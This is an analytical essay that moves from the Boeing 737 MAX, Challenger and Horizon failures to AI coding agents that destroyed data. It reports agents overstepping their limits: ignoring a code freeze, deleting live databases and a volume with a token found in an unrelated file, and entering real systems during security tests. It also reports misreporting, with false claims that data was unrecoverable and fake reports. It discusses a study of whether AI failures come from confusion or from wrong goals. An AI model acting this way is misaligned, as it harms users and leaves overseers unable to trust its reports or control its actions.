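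Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short course without a flight simulator. In May and June 2013 a group of employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They noted that presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to certify designs on its behalf agreed to the plan.

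In its defence, Boeing correctly says that MCAS was part of the Speed Trim system and that its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, sometimes calling it new. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that the information had reached separate FAA groups in fragments, so nobody there could easily see what it implied. The FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and by early 2017 it had handed over final approval of the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS.

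On the morning of 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the Committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the manual should contain only what pilots need to fly. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't justify leaving out a system that could move the stabiliser repeatedly. The 2013 notes also record a different motive.

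Some people at Boeing had noticed the dangers. In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in successive versions of a design document but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. In December 2015 an authorised employee asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 someone asked again, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. That month an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is what happened on both flights that crashed.

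Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing tested this rating. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser in a simulator and watched how pilots responded, but left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The test pilots therefore had a simpler and clearer problem to solve than a real crew would.

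### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic in Bali replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS kept pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem, and the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Like the supervisor who arrived late at Three Mile Island, he could look at the problem without having to work the controls. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

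The next morning a new crew took off at about 6.20. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and it shook for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for a while, though there is no sign that they knew this.

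Once the flaps were up again, MCAS activated about every 15 seconds. The captain countered it with the trim switches for more than five minutes, while the first officer answered air traffic control and searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist. That checklist matched his instrument readings, but they needed the one for a runaway stabiliser.

At 6.30.48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated.

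| Time | MCAS pushed nose down for | Stabiliser setting afterwards | First officer then trimmed nose up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.31.00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 6.31.15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds |
| 6.31.27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 6.31.43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |

MCAS had pushed the nose down for 23 seconds, and the first officer had trimmed it up for 10. He was also pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. He may not have realised how much the captain had been trimming. He said the aircraft was going down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was okay. The recording stopped at 6.31.54.

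The crew had nine minutes between the first activation and the crash, enough time to reach two switches. But each time the captain trimmed the nose back up, the problem seemed to go away, and the other warnings suggested different faults.

### Between the crashes

Within ten days, Boeing and the FAA had each issued instructions on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. Neither document mentioned MCAS, which Boeing first named in a message to airlines on 10 November. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and relied on the new instructions while Boeing changed the software.

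On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor failed just after take-off and read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the instructions advised. By then the stabiliser was well out of position, and with the engines still at take-off thrust, the aircraft was flying so fast that the stabiliser was very hard to move by hand. Flight data suggest that the crew turned the motor back on. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

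SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports the Ethiopian investigators' view that the crew could not have recovered. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought that correct use of the existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. When Ethiopia left the board's comments out of the final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The crew probably made their task harder by leaving the thrust high. But they took the main step in the instructions and still lost control, so a warning to pilots was a poor substitute for repairing the software. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

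### The investigations and the criminal cases

The House Committee blamed Boeing for mistaken assumptions and a lack of openness, and the FAA for growing too close to the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote the report, but its main findings about Boeing rest on the company's own documents. The staff wrote that it "is difficult to know" whether Boeing had deceived pilots deliberately or merely shown poor judgement. According to Aviation Safety Network, the Indonesian investigation found that a design with one sensor had met all the certification requirements. This compliance, which Boeing has used as a defence, mainly shows that the requirements were too weak.

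In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge later if the company met certain conditions. Forkner was the only individual they tried, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* sets out what followed. In May 2024 the Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that Boeing would not be prosecuted. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent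 monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, though he agreed with the victims' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. Families of the dead appealed, but the Fifth Circuit turned them down in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), ruling that the law on victims' rights did not let it review the merits of a dismissal. It refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its decision took effect on 18 June. The Department can bring the charge again only if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

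No court has therefore tried Boeing on the evidence. The company's admission carries some weight, but it was part of a bargain, as Navinder Sarao's was after the flash crash. Boeing was also charged with conspiring to deceive a regulator, not with killing anyone. A court came closest to connecting the deception to the deaths in October 2022, when O'Connor ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died.

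### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had found erosion on O-rings from earlier flights, which was not supposed to happen. But each shuttle returned safely, so they gradually began treating the erosion as an acceptable risk. On 27 January 1986, the night before a launch in freezing weather, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold might keep the O-rings from sealing. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

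NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they had little data on launches in such cold. Vaughan concluded that the managers sincerely believed in their decision and had followed the normal procedures. She argued against the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly break safety norms after weighing the likely gains against the likely losses.

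Her account explains how competent people can ignore a danger they have recorded themselves. It is a weaker excuse than it may seem, because taking a run of lucky flights as proof of safety is an error of reasoning that managers of a space programme should know to avoid.

### Whether Boeing drifted or chose

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's account to Boeing and then to AI companies. They argue that organisations drift towards disaster "not through negligence or malice" but because of commercial pressure, past success, information that fails to reach the people who need it, and regulators who grow too trusting.

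Vaughan's account partly fits the MAX. The FAA had come to rely on Boeing, and Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots' reactions for all its models, presumably because they had seemed to work. But central to Vaughan's account is that NASA's engineers saw damaged seals on flight after flight, whereas MCAS was new to airliners and had no run of harmless failures to make anyone complacent. Barkett and colleagues similarly stretch the idea when they apply it to Three Mile Island, describing workarounds that became habits over years, although the reactor was almost new.

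Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew the hazards behind such disasters well beforehand but, for social, political and economic reasons, did not act on them. They reject the view that these disasters are freak accidents. In their account, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on MCAS.

The emails partly support the claim by Kroll and colleagues that the hazards were well known, since people at Boeing had raised the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated activations and the possibility that a pilot would react slowly. But not everyone involved knew all of this. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The employee who asked about faulty readings received a false reassurance. The Committee's staff also picked these messages out of some 600,000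 pages when they already knew which ones mattered. Kroll and colleagues also write that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system, which is hard to reconcile with their claim.

Barkett and colleagues concede that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks", while Kroll and colleagues say that we should generally assume that the people running a system act in good faith. An organisation can contain both that knowledge and good faith, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Barkett and colleagues' further claim that drift involves no negligence is less convincing. Dennis Thompson argued that negligent ignorance is no excuse, and a chief engineer who approves software that can push an airliner's nose down ought to find out how many sensors it relies on.

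The 2013 plan is an even bigger problem for the drift account. Vaughan described information getting lost through the ordinary division of labour, but Boeing's employees wrote down a plan to draw less attention to MCAS. This doesn't make them fully amoral calculators. The investigations produced no document in which anyone at Boeing estimated the chance of a crash and accepted it to save money. MCAS was still the weaker version then, and the employees were weighing the cost of training and seem to have taken safety for granted. The FAA came closer to a calculation in December 2018, when it had an estimate of future crashes and let the fleet keep flying.

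Nobody intended the crashes, so they still count as harm without villainy, but the lack of intent excuses very little. It rules out murder, but Boeing admitted to deception, the safety assessment was negligent, and after the first crash Boeing and the FAA accepted a known risk on behalf of passengers who had no say in it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. Elish sees this in the treatment of the operators at Three Mile Island and of the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people.

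On that flight, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330. The autopilot and the computer protection that normally prevents a stall both switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Lowering the nose early enough would have saved it, so the pilots were easy to blame. But the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then gave them full control just as the speed sensors failed. This accident fits Lisanne Bainbridge's argument about fading skills better than Three Mile Island does. It fits Elish's definition less neatly, because she describes operators with limited control, and these pilots lacked understanding more than control.

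The pilots of the MAX are a clearer example. After the crashes, some commentators questioned their ability, although the Lion Air captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The criticism had some basis, because his first officer's training records mentioned trouble with flying by hand. But three crews met the same fault, and the NTSB found that none reacted as Boeing had assumed, which suggests that the assumption was wrong. Even the Fifth Circuit wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused the crashes. That explanation leaves out the faulty sensor and hardly fits the crew of flight 302, who used the right switches. Most of the blame eventually fell on Boeing, but only after a second crash made it hard to blame one crew or one airline.

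This can get much worse when courts trust the software, as they did in the British Post Office's Horizon scandal. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run its branches, after its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters could not inspect the software. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes. Nobody intended the bugs, but that does not excuse anyone who kept prosecuting people after learning about them.

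## AI agents that destroyed data and services, 2025 and 2026

The user of an AI coding agent can ask it what it did, which sub-postmasters could not do with Horizon, but the answer may be false. In July 2025 an agent made by the American company Replit deleted a live database, then wrongly told its user that he could not recover the data.

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that runs the model's commands. The model reads files and error messages and writes a command, and the program returns the result so that the model can write the next one. The agent can do anything that its passwords and permissions allow. At Replit, Amazon and a small company called PocketOS, those permissions were wide enough for an agent to delete things that nobody wanted deleted.

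### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying to build an application for its members without a developer. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and let an agent write the code, a practice called "vibe coding". After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

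Nothing stopped the agent because the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit gave users no way to enforce one. The agent also had direct access to the live data, since Replit's applications used a single database for both testing and real customers. On whether this was its own fault, SaaStr said it had never imagined that the two would share a database. But Lemkin had to repeat an order many times, which should have suggested that the agent would not reliably follow it.

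The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. The agent may have been wrong about rollback because it lacked those documents, but that does not explain Lemkin's other complaint, reported by NDTV, that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

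Many news stories quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. The statement is weak evidence of why the agent deleted anything, because the model produced it afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and was wrong about rollback in the same exchange. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", according to Fortune, although Lemkin had been building the application for nine days.

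Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Within days Replit began giving each application separate development and live databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also improved the restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a mode for planning changes without making them. The separate databases would probably have prevented the deletion, and they work even if the agent ignores its instructions. But SaaStr pointed out that users still could not truly enforce a code freeze.

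Lemkin later told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known more about AI, but that he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had lost a customer-facing system for 13 hours in mid-December. Its four sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. One senior employee called this outage and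 another "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published correction, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The company also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

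The Financial Times report and Amazon's correction are mostly compatible. The Financial Times described what the agent did, while Amazon described why the agent was able to do it. Amazon's correction does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with the right permissions, but it also could have left the environment alone with the permissions it had. An explanation that mentions only the permissions is therefore true but incomplete.

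The main dispute is whether it mattered that the tool was an AI agent. Amazon said that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It was right about the permissions, because an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment only if a person tells it to or has written that step into a script. According to the Financial Times, Kiro selected the step itself. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its correction gave no figures.

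Evidence is missing about what the engineers asked Kiro to do and what they approved. "User error" is a reasonable description if somebody read and accepted a plan that included deleting the environment, but it is misleading if Kiro was running without approvals and the engineers expected a small repair. Amazon wrote an internal analysis of the outage but has not published it.

"User error" is also an odd name for a badly configured role, since the person who starts an agent may not be the one who sets its permissions. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accused Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, writes mockingly, but the conflict of interest he describes is real, because Amazon sells such tools to its customers. The engineers were in a moral crumple zone, though a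 mild one, because Amazon blamed the user without naming anyone and its main remedy, compulsory peer review for access to live systems, was a change to the organisation.

Amazon and the Financial Times also disagreed about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

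In March Amazon published another correction, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them had involved AI tools and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". But by Amazon's own account, an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The advice was one of the causes, so "unrelated" is wrong, though Amazon can fairly say that its systems should have limited the effect of one engineer's mistake.

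### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that did not match. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

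The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume holding the live database.

Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions both told the agent to avoid destructive actions, but these were only text for the model to read. The rule the agent quoted afterwards was about git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and did not mention databases, although its purpose was clear enough. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data.

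Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the company had not made the choice obvious. He also explained that the deletion took effect at once because the agent used an older interface for programs, which had no delay and required no confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

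Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane had written his post before the recovery, so its many readers would have thought the lasting damage was much greater than it was.

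Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and promised to make clearer what each token could do. It had good reason to make these changes earlier. On 13 April, eleven days before Crane's loss, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and lost live data. A Railway employee replied that the command "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". Railway also warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted all its backups. The company knew of the risk and accepted it, leaving customers to read the warning.

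The earlier case supports part of Amazon's argument, because the customer's report mentions no AI agent and describes an ordinary human mistake. It also weakens Abdelwahab's claim that people, unlike agents, can tell a live system from a test one. But antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody had asked Crane's agent to delete anything.

### Who was held responsible

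Lemkin blamed Replit, which largely accepted the blame. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Replit as both the developer and the deployer of the agent. Crane blamed Cursor for an agent that broke its rules, but thought Railway's failures were "arguably worse" because they affected every customer with live data there. He said little about his own part, although he had stored the token without checking what it allowed and had no recent backup outside Railway. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

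Amazon employed the engineers, made the tool and hosted the damaged service. Lemkin and Crane could argue publicly with their suppliers, which both admitted mistakes within days. Amazon's engineers could speak to a newspaper only anonymously, while the company published the official explanation.

The makers of the underlying models received the least attention. One defence is that they do not control the passwords, databases and backups of every company that uses a model, whereas Replit and Railway could have prevented these losses whatever the model did. But the models issued the delete commands without asking, and only their makers can retrain them. Crane was already using an expensive, leading model with explicit rules, so advice to buy a better one would not have helped him. Replit and Railway deserve most of the blame because they ran systems in which one mistaken command could reach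 live data, but the model makers are responsible for how often their models issue such commands.

### Later incidents

Similar reports continued through 2026. In July the investor Matt Shumer said that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup. The agent was in a mode that gave it a high degree of autonomy, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*. Later that month, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described a developer whose agent, running Claude Opus 5, destroyed a live database after mistaking it for the test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

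In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of The Challenge, a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The producers lost "hundreds of days" of work and postponed the premiere, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. The losses at Replit and PocketOS also looked permanent at first, so early reports like these need checking later.

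These cases suggest that the changes at Replit and Railway protected those companies' customers but did little for anyone else. Shumer's files were on his own computer, where no hosting company could impose a delay.

### Counting the incidents

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) starts from 16,586 problem reports on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity, and 170 of the 547 involved data loss. More than 65 per cent of the failures arose while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, the kind of work that went wrong at PocketOS.

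Other counts give very different totals because they define an incident differently:

| Source | Incidents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 | Agents acting clearly against the user's intention |
| Kumar and colleagues | 92 | Agent and other AI failures with no attacker |
| Cyera | 188 | Harm to organisations with no outside attacker |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 | Safety failures reported by users of coding tools |
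| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 695 | Failures in dealings between people and agents |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) has the largest total partly because it searched two general repositories of AI incidents for titles containing "bot" or "agent". Its total therefore probably includes many incidents involving chatbots that could not have deleted a database. Cyera, the security company that published *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, sells protection against such failures, so it has a commercial reason to find many of them.

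These totals don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. A hundred deletions in ten thousand tasks would be much more alarming than a hundred in a billion. A rising count also doesn't show that agents are getting more dangerous, since more people now use them.

The catalogues also over-represent failures that did harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records 92 failures without an attacker, of which 87 (95 per cent) had real consequences. An agent that nearly deletes a database rarely makes the news, so most near misses never reach a registry, and that percentage overstates how often failures cause harm.

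The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Among the cases in which a generative AI system acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 54 per cent of those with fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those where a person had to approve actions. They rightly warn against using these figures to judge how well a safeguard works. The group with approvals contained only one failure without an attacker and one attack in the wild. Most of the rest came from researchers reporting or demonstrating weaknesses, which seldom hurt anyone.

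Slow failures are harder to find than dramatic ones. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development project. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month, and the developer didn't notice until six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of about $30. Companies also have little reason to publicise their own losses. The programmer Herb Sutter writes in *Poll* that he regularly hears from companies whose agents have unexpectedly deleted live data. Although anecdotal, his reports suggest that only a fraction of cases become public.

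The details that would explain a public incident may stay private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting does not capture enough information, such as the user's instructions, to understand what went wrong. The Kiro dispute is an example. An employer can also remove mentions of AI from its records. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that an internal Amazon document first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss them.

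Public databases sometimes err in the other direction and overstate the damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with summaries written by AI. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Another entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, leaves out Railway's recovery and reports a 30-hour outage. When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer from Railway, but his customers were already working again from the old backup. A count of lasting data losses based on these entries would wrongly include both incidents.

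## Whether AI agents fail like machines or like wrongdoers

Counting incidents does not explain why an agent did harm. A boiler has no aims and bursts when its iron gives way, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, even if that goal is only to finish a repair. The methods developed for boilers, signals and power grids should carry over fairly well if agents do harm by blundering, but they may fail if agents do harm because they are pursuing something their users don't want, since an agent, unlike a boiler, could act against the safeguard itself.

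### The "hot mess" paper

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether AI models fail more often because they pursue a wrong goal or because they are muddled, by giving a model the same task many times. A model with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a muddled model's failures should vary. The paper concludes that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

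They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance ÷ error

It runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong identically, to 1, when the errors have no consistent pattern.

Programming tasks are a convenient example because automatic tests check each attempt, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For each test, bias² is the squared gap between the average score and 1, and variance is the average squared gap between the individual scores and that average. The task's bias² and variance are the averages of these values over all the tests. Suppose two agents each attempt a task ten times, and ten tests check each attempt.

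| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | The same 3 tests in every attempt | Each of the 10 tests in 3 attempts |
| Error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0.70 |

Agent B's average score on each test is 0.7, so its bias² is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Both agents fail 30 per cent of the time, but A has a fixed flaw and B is unreliable.

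### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which are much weaker than today's best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real programming problems with 30 attempts at each, and questions about the model's attitude to things like being switched off. The researchers picked out one of the attitude questions for its high variance, and Sonnet 4 changed its answer to that question almost every time.

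Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that a model's errors become more incoherent the longer it reasons or the more actions it takes. Length seems to matter apart from difficulty, which is bad news for agents that work over many steps. Harder tasks do take longer and cause more mistakes of every kind, but the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same programming problem. The longer attempts scored about as well, yet their errors were much less consistent.

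The effect of a model's size was less clear. On easier general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were more incoherent. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

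Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as theory predicts. Agents can rarely do this, because many of their actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone.

### Objections to the measure

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects to the word "incoherent". The word ordinarily suggests a confused agent that can't carry out a plan, but the paper uses it to describe only the mix of errors, not their number. A model that almost never fails could still have an incoherence score close to 1, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. One commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to vary moves at random, so a perfect player could count as highly incoherent.

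The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose an agent deletes live data in one attempt out of 100 and is scored only on whether it avoids doing so. Its average score is 0.99, so its bias² is 0.0001, its variance is 0.0099 and its incoherence is 0.99. These figures are the same whether the agent misread a file name or was carrying out a plan, so any rare failure, including sabotage, looks like an accident on this measure.

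Bias is just as ambiguous, because it can come from either inability or a wrong goal. The post points out that the smallest models in the curve experiment were consistently wrong because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. A fall in bias as models grow is therefore weak evidence that wrong goals are becoming rarer.

The post also criticizes the paper for assuming away deceptive models, which would behave well while being measured. Hägele and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

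In a reply, the paper's team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some passages overstated what the results meant for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The current version calls the measure "error-incoherence". The team also conceded that it had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

One commenter defended the underlying idea, arguing that a very capable model with a wrong goal would know the best way to pursue it and so should do much the same thing each time. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that a model is not of this kind. That seems right, but the commenter thought this evidence was "extremely weak" about much more capable AI.

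Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single measure mixes failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, act without checking a fact it could easily have checked, or understand the situation and do harm anyway. The post proposes repeating the forgotten information just before the risky step, or letting the agent ask for more. If the harm stops, the agent's values were probably not to blame. Such tests would be more informative than a variance figure, but the post reports no results from them. Jer Crane's agent at PocketOS ran only once before it deleted his data, so nobody can tell from that incident alone whether it would have done so again.

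### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic has rerun some of its own incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

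At first the incidents looked like an ordinary accident to which several parties had contributed. An outside partner had built the tests, somebody had set them up wrongly, and the models had acted on false information. In July the company judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that judgement. The company decided it should not have relied on what the models said they believed, and now described their behaviour as misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developers intended. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly continued the task even when it might do harm.

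In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 explained away considerable evidence that it was dealing with real systems. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same pieces of evidence one at a time. Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the record and strengthened the hints, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

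One of the other models stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, although in most reruns it continued. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A person who reasoned like Mythos 5 would have a poor excuse under Dennis Thompson's standard for excusing ignorance, because the ignorance was at least convenient.

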